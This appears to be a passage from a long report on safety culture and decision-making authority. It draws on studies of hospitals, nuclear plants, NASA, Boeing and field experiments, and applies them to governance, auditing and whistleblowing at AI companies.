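Even the injury and error counts in this research depend on people's willingness to report. Edmondson (1996) encountered this problem in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a study of drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more detected errors. The highest rate of detected errors among the units was about ten times the lowest.

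Better leadership was unlikely to have made nurses careless. Edmondson suspected that nurses in better-led units were more willing to talk about their errors, so she sent a research assistant, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, to observe the units and interview staff. In some units nurses discussed mistakes freely, and in others they feared getting into trouble. The assistant's ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors. With only eight units, the study could not establish how common the pattern is, and nobody knew how many errors each unit had actually made. But it showed that a unit's error count can be low because staff don't talk about their mistakes.

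Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti's *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (2008) compared American construction firms' official injury logs with medical claims and found that firms with a poor safety climate left more injuries out of their logs. Official records can therefore make these firms look safer than they are, which hides part of any real link between climate and accidents. This bias works in the opposite direction to the one from mood, so the published correlations could be too high or too low.

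Suppose staff at an AI company make 100 serious errors a year with its AI agents and report 20 of them. The company improves its culture, errors fall to 60, and staff now report half of them. The board sees reports rise by 50%, from 20 to 30, in a year when errors fell by 40%. If the board then cuts managers' bonuses, managers will learn to discourage reports.

Boards can avoid this mistake by also tracking a measure that does not depend on anyone's honesty, such as the number of errors that automatic logs record or customers find first. A company could also plant known faults in test runs and check how many its staff report. If staff report a growing share of the planted faults while customers find fewer real ones, a rise in internal reports is probably good news.

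### What outside ratings measure at AI companies

The best-known public rating of AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, each grading only the areas they knew. No company got more than a C+ overall.

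Four of the indicators concern governance and accountability. One is whether a company's legal structure puts safety above profit. The other three are about whistleblowing, and cover how much of its policy the company publishes, how good the policy is, and whether staff can raise concerns without retaliation. To judge the policies, the institute scored 29 features from 0 to 10, such as anonymous channels and protection for people who report a broken safety commitment. Anthropic had the highest average, 5.7. All nine companies scored zero for monitoring whether a whistleblower suffers retaliation in the year after an investigation, and for measuring how well their reporting systems work.

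*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, is narrower and scores only what 12 companies promise in their published safety frameworks. Its governance score covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them, as well as audits, board oversight, culture and openness. The median company scored 20% on governance and 18% overall.

Five companies appear in both ratings. The letter grades and the whistleblowing scores in this table come from the index, and the percentages come from SaferAI:

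| Company | Overall grade | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | Framework, overall | Framework, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 5.7 | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | C | 5.4 | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | 5.6 | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 4.7 | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | F | F | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |

Of the index's other four companies, Alibaba Cloud got a D− for governance, and DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai each got an F. SaferAI's percentages come from a study that assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so individual scores may have changed.

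Both ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but they can differ sharply on culture. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture" because xAI promises in its framework to protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute looked for details of such a policy and found very few. SaferAI also gave 90% to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. Nvidia got the highest mark for building awareness of risk into daily work, at 75%, because its framework describes interviews with engineers and regular safety drills, though the scoring did not require anyone to watch a drill or speak to an engineer.

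Both organisations acknowledge this limit. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public material and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies returned. It has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure.

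The index does assess some conduct. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked it down for enforcing an agreement that bars a former director from criticising the company, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. Other cases are harder to interpret from outside. OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature, and the company gave sexual discrimination as its reason. Those facts don't show what other employees concluded about speaking up.

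Edmondson's findings on hospital units are also a reason for caution about companies with no record of complaints. The index lists no reported cases of retaliation at DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, and its reviewers disagreed about how to treat this. The institute also counts having few public leaks as a sign of good practice, on the grounds that a healthy company deals with problems internally. But few leaks could equally mean that staff are afraid, and somebody would have to ask them to find out which is true.

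### What auditors could examine inside a company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, would have outside auditors examine the whole of an AI company, since a model can cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it. The auditors would check how the company makes safety decisions, protects its models from theft and uses AI internally. They would need access to the models and governance records, interviews with staff, and information about training and the allocation of computing power.

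Such records would let auditors compare what a company says with what it does. If executives call safety their first priority, an auditor could check how often the safety team got the computing power it asked for, and what happened to the last few launches it wanted to delay. The auditor could then ask junior staff about the same launches. Nuclear inspectors do something similar, and it reveals parts of the culture that a published framework cannot show.

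Different parts of a company change at different speeds, so under the proposal auditors would review governance and safety culture in depth from time to time, return after a serious incident or a major release, and use automatic monitoring for software that changes every day. They would state the conditions under which each finding remained valid. For example, a favourable view of a safety team should lapse if half the team resigns.

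Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice in AI, and they recommend it as a minimum for all developers of advanced models. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

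Auditors also need protection from commercial pressure. The proposal would require them to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a lenient firm. It does not claim that such audits have reduced accidents at AI companies, and it warns that they could become a box-ticking exercise. Staff may also be guarded with an auditor hired by their employer. Interviewers could help by speaking to them privately and reporting only what several of them say.

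### The missing staff surveys

No leading AI company is known to have published a staff survey of safety climate. The Future of Life Institute says a company following best practice would have at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence on the nine companies includes no such survey. xAI said it might survey its staff, but the survey would ask for their views on future developments in AI. Companies may well run private surveys, and some may have good results, but outsiders cannot use unpublished results.

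A published survey would be cheap compared with an audit, but a company could easily inflate the results. Employees who own shares have a reason to give flattering answers if investors will read the results, and a target of 70% gives managers a reason to press for such answers. An outside body should therefore run the survey and publish the exact questions and the response rate. It should also report results separately for safety staff, product teams and managers where the groups are large enough to keep answers anonymous, because an average of 80% would mean much less if most of the people who disagreed worked on the safety team.

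## Whether a culture can be changed on purpose, and whether the change lasts

Researchers have tested few programmes for changing culture against a control group, though consultants claim many successes. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, found only a handful of earlier studies that tried to improve safety climate, most of them by changing how supervisors deal with their staff. The experiments took place in factories, offices and hospitals, not at AI developers.

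### Telling supervisors what their workers hear

Dov Zohar, who began the research on safety climate, has also tried to improve that climate. Workers judge how much safety matters partly from what their supervisor brings up in ordinary conversation, whatever the company's policy. In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), he therefore gave line supervisors weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety, based on interviews with their workers. *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) reports that the share of conversations related to safety rose from 9% to 58%. Minor injuries fell in the 18 groups whose supervisors got feedback and did not change in 18 control groups.

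*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) reports a randomised trial with 364 workers in 26 teams at a company that builds sections of large metal structures. Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team at random times and asked how much their supervisor had seemed to care about safety, speed and teamwork when they last spoke. Half the supervisors then saw their team's average answers on a bar chart and set themselves a goal for each subject. They did this in two sessions, six weeks apart, each lasting no more than 45 minutes.

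Six to eight weeks after the programme, the average safety climate score in these supervisors' teams had risen from 3.32 to 3.93 out of 5, and in the control teams from 3.19 to 3.29. Two outside inspectors, who did not know which group each team was in, also rated the teams' protection against hazards before and after the programme. Their average rating rose from 6.0 to 7.8 out of 10 for the teams whose supervisors got feedback, and fell from 6.2 to 6.1 for the control teams. The inspectors' ratings are stronger evidence than the climate scores, because workers' moods cannot easily explain them.

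The trial covered one company and did not count injuries. One supervisor chosen to receive feedback was about to retire and refused, so the researchers swapped that team with one from the control group, a small departure from random assignment. The published averages for talk about teamwork are below the minimum of the reported scale, so either the averages or the description of the scale must be wrong.

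Zohar and Luria studied what happens when the feedback stops. At an oil refinery with 13 supervisors and 121 workers, they also gave the results to section managers, who discussed them with each supervisor every two weeks. Senior managers got a summary with production figures, to show them that safety talk did not reduce output. In the refining section, safety came up in about 35% of supervisors' conversations with workers at the start and 50% after three months. Feedback then ended, but the figure kept rising, reaching about 70% during the next four months. Zohar and Luria think senior managers had come to see safety talk as part of a supervisor's job. The study compares the refinery only with its own past, and four months is a short follow-up.

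An AI company could copy the method cheaply. Each week, someone outside the team would ask a few engineers whether their last conversation with their manager was about the launch date or the safety tests, then show the manager how many gave each answer.

Bronkhorst and colleagues tried a broader programme with 520 health-care employees in five organisations. The intervention and control groups had similar safety climate and behaviour beforehand, but the intervention group did better afterwards. Within that group, scores were higher among employees who had seen their work procedures improve and whose supervisor supported the programme. Those employees may have been more positive about everything, but the pattern fits Zohar's view that staff take their cue from their direct boss.

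### Encouraging people to speak up and help

Edmondson's early research showed that psychological safety is correlated with learning, but it did not show whether managers can create it. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial at Sandoz, then the generic-drugs division of Novartis. The company emailed some managers to encourage regular one-to-one meetings with each team member, and attached a page of advice. One version of the advice suggested asking about the person's needs and ambitions, and another suggested discussing obstacles to their work. Managers in the control group heard only that a study of meeting habits was under way.

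The main analysis covered 544 teams with 4,349 employees. *Managing Culture*, a doctoral thesis that includes the trial (Fernández Castro, 2025), reports that the advice about personal needs raised team psychological safety by about 2% in six weeks, or less than two points on a 100-point scale. The advice about obstacles had half that effect, and the smaller effect could have been due to chance. In a 2022 version of the paper, Castro and colleagues report that the advice about personal needs raised scores by 4.4 points in the third of teams that started lowest. The highest third, which already scored above 90, did not improve.

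Sending a few emails costs so little that even a small gain may justify it. But the emails did not make employees feel freer to speak their minds in the company as a whole. This is a serious limitation for an AI developer, where an engineer with doubts about a release may have to contradict an executive several levels up. The trial also measured only attitudes, and only soon after the emails ended, so it cannot show whether the gain lasted or whether anyone reported more problems.

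Fernández Castro's thesis includes another randomised trial, in 78 branches of a Ugandan bank. Staff named the colleagues who helped them most, and in half the branches the most helpful fifth received a public award. Two months later, bankers in those branches were 21% more likely than others to volunteer advice for colleagues, and after six months they were 25% more likely. A repeat of the trial at a smaller bank also found an increase.

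The award raised volunteering only when other people would know what staff had chosen. When the bank promised to keep the choice private, 44% of staff volunteered in the award branches and 43% elsewhere. The award raised volunteering by 15% when colleagues would know and by 30% when top management would. In Schein's terms, it changed people's visible behaviour but perhaps not their underlying assumptions. Much safety work at an AI company, such as rereading test logs for something odd, is hard to see, so a prize might do more to encourage people to raise concerns in meetings than to look for problems.

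### A disputed trial in Turkey

The evidence for a more ambitious programme is weaker than it first appeared. Alan, Corekcioglu and Sutter (2021), in *Improving Workplace Climate in Large Corporations*, studied more than 3,000 head-office employees at 20 large companies in Turkey. Ten randomly chosen companies received five online workshops of about two hours each, with role-play about respectful language and good leadership. Their employees then spent eight weeks designing projects to improve relations at work and presented them to top executives. In one project, colleagues swapped desks for a few hours to try each other's jobs.

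Alan and colleagues reported that leaders in the trained companies were 4 percentage points less likely to quit. The researchers also had staff compete for money at a typing task, then let them pay to destroy some of a coworker's correct answers. Staff in the trained companies spent 12% less on sabotage, and they rated their workplaces as more satisfying and collegial.

*Robustness Reproducibility of “Improving Workplace Climate in Large Corporations”* (Hallman, Johannesson and Kujansuu, 2024) reanalysed the data and did not find robust support for any of the four main results. About a third of the employees had joined the study after the researchers had chosen which companies to train. When these employees were excluded, the effects on quitting, cooperative behaviour and workplace climate were no longer statistically significant. The late joiners in trained companies also differed from the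 late joiners in other companies on three of seven background characteristics, which could explain part of the apparent effect.

Dropping a third of the sample also makes a real effect harder to detect. Across all of Hallman and colleagues' tests, the average effect was still 62% of the original, and they did not have the raw data. The training may have helped, but the evidence from this trial is too weak for a company to rely on. The trial also measured how people treated one another, and a company whose staff treat each other well can still release a dangerous product.

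### Why the same checklist saved lives in one study and not in another

Studies of surgery come closer to measuring safety, because hospitals count deaths. From 2006 the US Veterans Health Administration trained its surgical teams in methods borrowed from airline crews. Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses attended a day of training together and learned to brief each other before each operation and debrief afterwards. Coaches then followed up every three months for a year.

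Neily and colleagues (2010) compared 74 hospitals that had joined the programme with 34 that had not yet joined. Surgical deaths fell by 18% in the first group and 7% in the second, and they fell further the longer a hospital had taken part. However, the hospitals were not randomly assigned. The trained hospitals began with a higher death rate, 17 per 1,000 operations a year against 15, and both groups ended at 14. Some of the larger fall may therefore have been a return to normal after an unusually bad year.

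The World Health Organization's surgical checklist builds similar conversations into every operation. Staff stop before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves by name, and discuss what might go wrong. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in a study of about 7,700 patients at eight hospitals around the world. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

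Ontario then told all its hospitals to use a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed.

The way the hospitals adopted the checklist probably explains part of the difference. The hospitals in the first study had volunteered, and each had a local team to introduce the checklist and train colleagues to use it. Ontario's hospitals had to publish how often they completed it, and nearly all reported figures close to 100%. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued that many teams had probably not really used it. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing their hands. An AI company with a pre-release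 checklist could easily have the same problem, and a high completion rate would hide it.

The study by Haynes and colleagues had no control group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes, such as staff taking more care while researchers were watching. Ontario's death rate was already less than half that of the hospitals in that study, which left less room for improvement. Ontario's results rule out a halving of deaths but not a reduction of up to about 20%.

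A later programme in South Carolina supports the idea that adoption matters. Hospitals could choose to join, and those that did got help adapting the checklist and persuading staff to use it. In the 14 that finished the programme, the death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while in the state's other hospitals it rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. But hospitals that complete a voluntary programme may be better managed anyway.

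Reviewers have found little other research of this quality. In a Cochrane review of medical evidence, Parmelli and colleagues (2011) screened more than 4,000 records for controlled studies of attempts to change organisational culture in health care. They accepted two, neither of them randomised. Both studies reported benefits but had a high risk of bias, so the reviewers could not recommend any strategy. Morello and colleagues (2013) reviewed 21 studies of hospital safety culture and found some support for regular ward visits by senior managers to discuss safety, and for programmes that combine several measures in one unit.

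### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

Researchers cannot run a randomised trial on a whole industry. The best-known case of an industry that improved its safety is American nuclear power after Three Mile Island. Within a year of the accident, the electricity companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could finish the whole industry. The law also required every company with a reactor to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeded the owner's insurance.

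INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies, who watch the work and can tell when workers don't follow a written procedure. INPO grades each plant and has discussed the results at meetings of the industry's chief executives, so a chief executive whose plant does poorly faces embarrassment in front of peers. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

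Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its managers did little. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote bluntly to the company's directors, and its top executives left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the regulator's power to punish.

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. No American power reactor has melted down since 1980. INPO probably contributed to this, but the regulator also became stricter and electricity markets began to reward plants that ran reliably. But in 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that inspectors had missed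 for years.

AI developers would find this system harder to accept. Most electricity companies in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing a visitor from another company how they worked. An AI developer would have to let a competitor's engineers watch its research. Developers also do not share the cost of one another's accidents, so each has less reason to pay for inspections.

### NASA and Boeing after their disasters

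NASA stopped shuttle flights for 32 months after the Challenger disaster. It redesigned the booster joints and created a new safety office at headquarters, and the shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew. During the 1990s, however, the shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power, and the shuttle programme still paid for much of the safety work. Before the loss of Columbia in 2003, NASA managers had a screensaver that counted down to a deadline for the space station. The official inquiry concluded that schedule pressure and a "silent" safety programme had returned.

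After Columbia, NASA created an engineering and safety centre with its own budget and experts, so that it could investigate problems without asking the programme for money. The shuttle flew 22 more missions safely before it retired in 2011. That record is weaker evidence of reform than it seems, because NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 67%.

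Boeing's reforms after the 737 MAX crashes included a board committee on safety, a chief aerospace safety officer and a channel called Speak Up for reporting concerns. In February 2024, an independent expert panel ordered by Congress reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Many employees did not understand the new safety system or trust the reporting channel to protect them, and managers could still investigate complaints from employees whose pay they decided.

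Nearly five years after the second crash, Boeing had changed its committees and job titles much more than the pressures on its factory floor. A few weeks before the report, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. In June 2025 the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight in its factory. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, the FAA said, a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who held delegated authority to approve an aircraft that did not meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

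The National Academies point to a better record at the aluminium producer Alcoa, which was both very safe and very profitable under Paul O'Neill from 1989 to 2000. O'Neill said safety should be a prerequisite, not a priority. He had more than a decade to apply this approach, but one well-known success cannot show how often it works.

### How quickly improvements fade

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) follows up an experiment years later, which researchers rarely do. The experiment, a randomised trial of management advice, began in 2008 in 28 textile plants owned by 17 firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month examining each plant and recommended changes from a list of 38 standard practices, such as daily quality meetings. They then spent four months helping the treatment plants make the changes, while the control plants got only the recommendations.

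Before the trial, the treatment plants already collected much of the information they needed. Of these plants, 93% recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29% looked at the records daily, and none had a standard way of analysing and acting on them. An AI company is in the same position if it logs every odd action by its agents but assigns nobody to read the logs.

The treatment plants, which received practical help, used 25% of the practices before the trial and 60% at its end. The control plants, which received only advice, went from 28% to 40%. When the researchers returned in 2017, the figures had fallen to 46% and 32%. The treatment plants had lost 40% of their gain in about eight years, and the control plants about two-thirds of theirs. If each group lost the same share of its remaining gain each year, the treatment plants would lose half their gain in about 11 years and the control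 plants in about five.

The treated firms still produced 35% more per worker than the control firms, although the researchers estimated this from limited data. Managers at the treated firms had also copied many of the practices to the firms' other plants. Bloom and colleagues mention studies of smaller firms in which the benefits of lighter consulting faded within three years.

Plants were more likely to drop a practice when the plant manager changed, when the directors were busy, or when few other firms used it. All three conditions are likely at a fast-growing AI company, where managers change jobs often, executives have little time and many safety practices are new. Improvements there could fade much faster than at a family-owned textile mill. The practices in the trial also helped the mills make money, an advantage that a safety practice lacks if it delays a product.

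### Whether AI companies have enough time

Improvements lasted longest when someone kept checking on them and a senior manager had to respond. The refinery's supervisors answered to section managers every two weeks, and nuclear executives had to answer to their peers. NASA's reforms after Challenger weakened as funding for oversight shrank. Training alone has a poorer record, although few researchers have tracked its effects for long enough to be sure.

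Some useful changes are quick, but others take years. The supervisors in Zohar and Polachek's study changed how they talked within 12 weeks, and the Indian plants adopted most of their new practices within about a year. The American nuclear power industry took a decade or more to improve its record, and five years of reform at Boeing did not prevent the missing bolts. AI developers release new models every few months, and Anthropic replaced its May 2025 safety policy after nine months. A company could introduce a new routine, such as having outsiders call its engineers, between one model and the next. But it would probably release many models before it knew whether its staff would still object to a launch when their bonuses depended on launching.

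Rapid growth makes a culture change harder to sustain. If a company doubles its staff in a year, half its employees never saw the earlier incident that led to a safety rule and may see the rule as pointless. The aircraft carriers kept their habits despite constant turnover because crew members taught one another, including during the months of training at sea before each deployment. An AI company that wanted the same result would have to give experienced engineers time to train new ones, even when that delayed a launch.

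## What field evidence shows about decentralised decision-making

An organisation can use one written rule to change who has the authority to make a decision, which is much quicker than changing a culture. Economists have studied the effects of such changes, mostly in government offices and factories rather than AI companies, and have usually measured prices, output and sales.

### Procurement officers in Pakistan

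The strongest evidence is a randomised experiment with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. The officers buy supplies such as paper for government offices. They choose the supplier, but a monitor in the accounts office must approve the paperwork before payment and can keep asking for more documents.

For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) worked with the provincial government to change these rules. One group of officers got more autonomy, including some cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents a monitor could demand. A second group could earn bonuses for getting good value. A third got both, and a fourth carried on as before. Autonomy alone cut the prices officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. Bonuses alone had little effect on average, and adding them to autonomy brought no clear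 further saving.

Giving officers more authority helped most where their monitors had been using it badly. Some monitors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Officers under these monitors gained most from autonomy because it freed them from the delays. Bonuses did not help them, since officers could not make the monitor act faster. Under prompt monitors, autonomy made little difference, but bonuses lowered prices.

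Bandiera and colleagues conclude in VoxDev's *Autonomy* that checks before each purchase probably do more harm than good in many places, and that governments could combine more autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. They also warn that greater autonomy might attract dishonest people to the job, an effect that would take years to appear.

An AI company could apply the same test to its own reviewers. If a central team takes three weeks to approve each change to an internal AI tool and almost never finds a fault, the company may do better to let engineers make the changes and audit a sample later. Later audits suit stationery purchases because overpaying for paper does little damage, but they would be a poor safeguard for a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

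### Public projects in Nigeria and Ghana

Studies of other civil services suggest that the Pakistani result also holds elsewhere. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2013) used independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects in Nigeria and a survey of how the 63 organisations responsible for them managed their staff. Completion rates were 18% higher where staff autonomy was one standard deviation greater, roughly the gap between an average organisation and one in the top sixth, and 14% lower where organisations made one standard deviation more use of incentives and monitoring. The published version (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) reports the same pattern, as does *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams), which covers 3,600 projects in Ghana.

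These are correlations. A ministry may watch its staff closely because its projects have gone badly, or trust them because they are good at their jobs. Consistent with the Pakistani experiment, though, the link between autonomy and completion was stronger in organisations where more officials reported seeing corruption, according to IGC (2014), a research centre that supported the Nigerian work. Closer supervision reduces corruption only if the supervisors are honest.

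### Factories in the 2008 recession

The most direct evidence on adaptiveness comes from the recession that began in 2008. Managers got contradictory advice at the time. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a business research firm, recommended decentralisation in June 2009 and centralisation that December.

*Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) compared manufacturers in ten countries by their structure before the crisis. Interviewers had asked plant managers at the time how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on new products, marketing and hiring. To avoid bias, the researchers hid the scoring from the managers and the firms' performance from the interviewers.

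In industries whose exports fell, sales dropped by 8.2% a year at decentralised firms and 11.8% at centralised ones. In other industries, there was almost no difference between the two. In a separate survey of about 8,800 American factories, the corresponding gap was 3.5 percentage points. Decentralised firms had not been growing faster before the crisis, and their advantage disappeared after about five years.

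Aghion and colleagues think decentralised firms did better because their plant managers understood fast-changing conditions sooner than headquarters could. In the American data, decentralisation was most valuable in industries where factories had begun adding and dropping products much more often. This fits Hayek's argument about local knowledge and Burns and Stalker's argument about changing conditions.

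Nobody assigned these firms to be centralised or decentralised, so some other difference between them might explain part of the gap. Aghion and colleagues controlled for many firm characteristics and found a similar pattern among plants of the same company, which makes this explanation less likely. Their result concerns the power of plant managers, who run whole factories, so it does not show that shop-floor workers should decide more.

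Firms rarely changed their structure quickly, even when it no longer suited them. The chemical company DuPont was centralised when the depression of 1920–21 hit. One senior manager wanted to appoint a "dictator", while another wanted to let each product division adjust for itself. They argued for months as losses grew. In September 1921, DuPont gave the head of each division full authority, subject only to the company's executive committee. An AI company will not have months to decide who may act if its model starts to misbehave.

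### When central control is worth its cost

Aghion and colleagues use a simple model to show why a crisis could favour either structure. A plant manager knows which choice is best for the firm but may prefer another. Headquarters can pay to watch the results and overrule a bad choice, but it does not always recognise one. The net benefit of central control is

P × (1 − α) × k − C

where P is the chance that headquarters recognises what the manager has chosen, α is the chance that the manager's preferred choice is also the firm's best, k is the cost of a wrong choice, and C is the cost of watching.

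For example, let α be 0.7, k £10 million and C £1 million. In calm times, headquarters might recognise a bad choice 80% of the time (P = 0.8). Central control is then worth 0.8 × 0.3 × £10 million − £1 million, or £1.4 million. In a turbulent market, falling sales could be due to the manager's choice or to the market, so P might drop to 0.3. Central control then loses £100,000, so the firm should leave the decision to the plant.

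But if a wrong choice would cost £1 billion, central control is worth £89 million even at the lower value of P. The recession study covered decisions such as whether to launch a product or hire a worker, where k is usually modest, so its results give little support for letting a product team decide alone whether to release a dangerous AI model.

The model also assumes that headquarters suffers the consequences of a bad choice. If executives and the product team both profit from a launch that harms people outside the company, moving the decision to headquarters won't correct the problem. This is a reason for outside control, but it doesn't favour either centralised or decentralised decision-making.

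### Firms that removed their managers

Some companies have gone much further than giving plant managers more power. Lee and Edmondson (2017), in *Self-managing organizations*, call an organisation self-managing only if it formally abolishes the reporting line between manager and subordinate at every level. Only a few of the case studies they reviewed were of organisations that met this definition.

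Even companies that decentralised much of their decision-making kept some decisions at the top. At Morning Star, an American tomato processor, employees negotiate written agreements with one another about who will do what, and elected committees settle pay, but the founder still decides strategy. Zappos, an online shoe retailer owned by Amazon, replaced its managers in 2013 with a system called Holacracy, in which people work according to detailed written roles. Its chief executive, Tony Hsieh, still set strategy, while personnel staff and senior employees decided whom to hire and fire.

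Holacracy gave some junior people at Zappos more say. Staff could propose changes to any role or policy in their own group, and one former customer service representative told Fortune that the system let his ideas be heard. But the system was complicated. After two years the average employee had 7.4 formal roles instead of one, and a former employee called it a social experiment that created "chaos and uncertainty". In March 2015 Hsieh asked employees to commit to the system or take a payment to leave. Fortune (2016) reports that 260 people, 18% of the workforce, left.

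Zappos later brought managers back, according to Quartz, after an executive acknowledged "big challenges" in its business results. It moved to an internal market in which teams keep their own accounts and sell services to one another. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the trouble Holacracy caused. It is also hard to learn from the employees who stayed, because many who disliked the system had left.

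Buurtzorg, a Dutch home-care organisation founded in 2006, lets its nurses decide how much care each patient needs. Regional coaches advise them, and a small central office handles money and administration. *Implementing Buurtzorg-derived models in the home care setting* describes more than 10,000 nurses and assistants in 850 teams, each with at most 12 nurses. In *Home Care by Self-Governing Nursing Teams*, Gray, Sarnak and Burgers report that patients and staff rate Buurtzorg highly and that it "appears to provide" good care at lower cost than its competitors.

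KPMG's analysis of Buurtzorg, which adjusted for differences between patients, found lower home-care costs but roughly average total costs once it counted hospitals, doctors and nursing homes. A service can look cheap because other parts of the health system provide more of the care. Consultants had earlier estimated that Buurtzorg cut hours of care by 50% and could save the Dutch health system about 40%, according to an article published by the LSE.

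People with a stake in these organisations have written or shaped much of the published record. John Bunch, who helped lead the adoption of Holacracy at Zappos, co-wrote the *Harvard Business Review* article from which Lee and Edmondson took their figure for roles per employee. One of Hsieh's former chiefs of staff contributed to the Quartz article, and Morning Star founded an institute to promote self-management. Insiders may describe the daily work accurately, but they are less likely to look for failures. Journals and magazines also have little reason to write about a firm that tried self-management and quietly gave up.

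The wider research that Lee and Edmondson reviewed covers milder reforms, such as self-managed teams inside ordinary firms. It generally links these reforms to better performance, although team members often rated their performance themselves. In one study, team members came to control one another as coercively as managers had. In another, teams dealt with conflict by rearranging their work so that they no longer had to cooperate. A similar response could be dangerous at an AI company, where colleagues might stop consulting a safety reviewer who kept raising awkward questions. Lee and Edmondson leave open whether self-managing organisations can be as reliable as hierarchies or cope with a crisis.

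### What the results can and can't say about safety

Most of these outcomes happen often enough to count. An officer buys paper many times a year, and every firm has sales. Disasters are much harder to study because they are rare. If decentralisation doubled a firm's yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, researchers who followed 665 decentralised and 665 centralised firms for three years would expect about four disasters in the first group and two in the second. In about 27% of such studies, the decentralised firms would, by chance, have no more disasters than the centralised ones. Researchers also could not detect the added risk from the firms' sales figures before a disaster happened.

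Two older studies measured safety. In one of them, in the 1970s, the social scientist Eric Trist and colleagues helped the Rushton coal mine in Pennsylvania to let a section of 27 volunteers organise their own work. Their foremen stopped being responsible for output and concentrated on safety. Inspectors found fewer breaches of safety law in this section than in the others. The volunteers may have been more careful to begin with, and a group this small has too few accidents for a reliable comparison. The foremen's new job may have mattered as much as the miners' freedom, because the foremen no longer had to choose between output and safety.

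Hechanova-Alampay and Beehr (2001) compared 24 work teams at a chemical company. Teams that felt more empowered had better safety records, but teams whose supervisors oversaw more people had worse ones. A company that gives its staff more freedom and then cuts the number of supervisors might therefore lose any safety it gained. The study concerns everyday workplace hazards, not rare catastrophes.

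### Whether AI moves decisions up or down

Earlier technology moved some decisions down to workers and others up to their bosses. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2014) starts from the idea that workers handle routine problems and pass unusual ones to their boss. Technology that gives workers better information lets them solve more problems themselves. Technology that makes communication easier has the opposite effect, because workers can more easily ask the boss and the boss can more easily step in. Among American and European manufacturers, planning software that informed plant managers was associated with more autonomy for them, and company data networks were associated with less.

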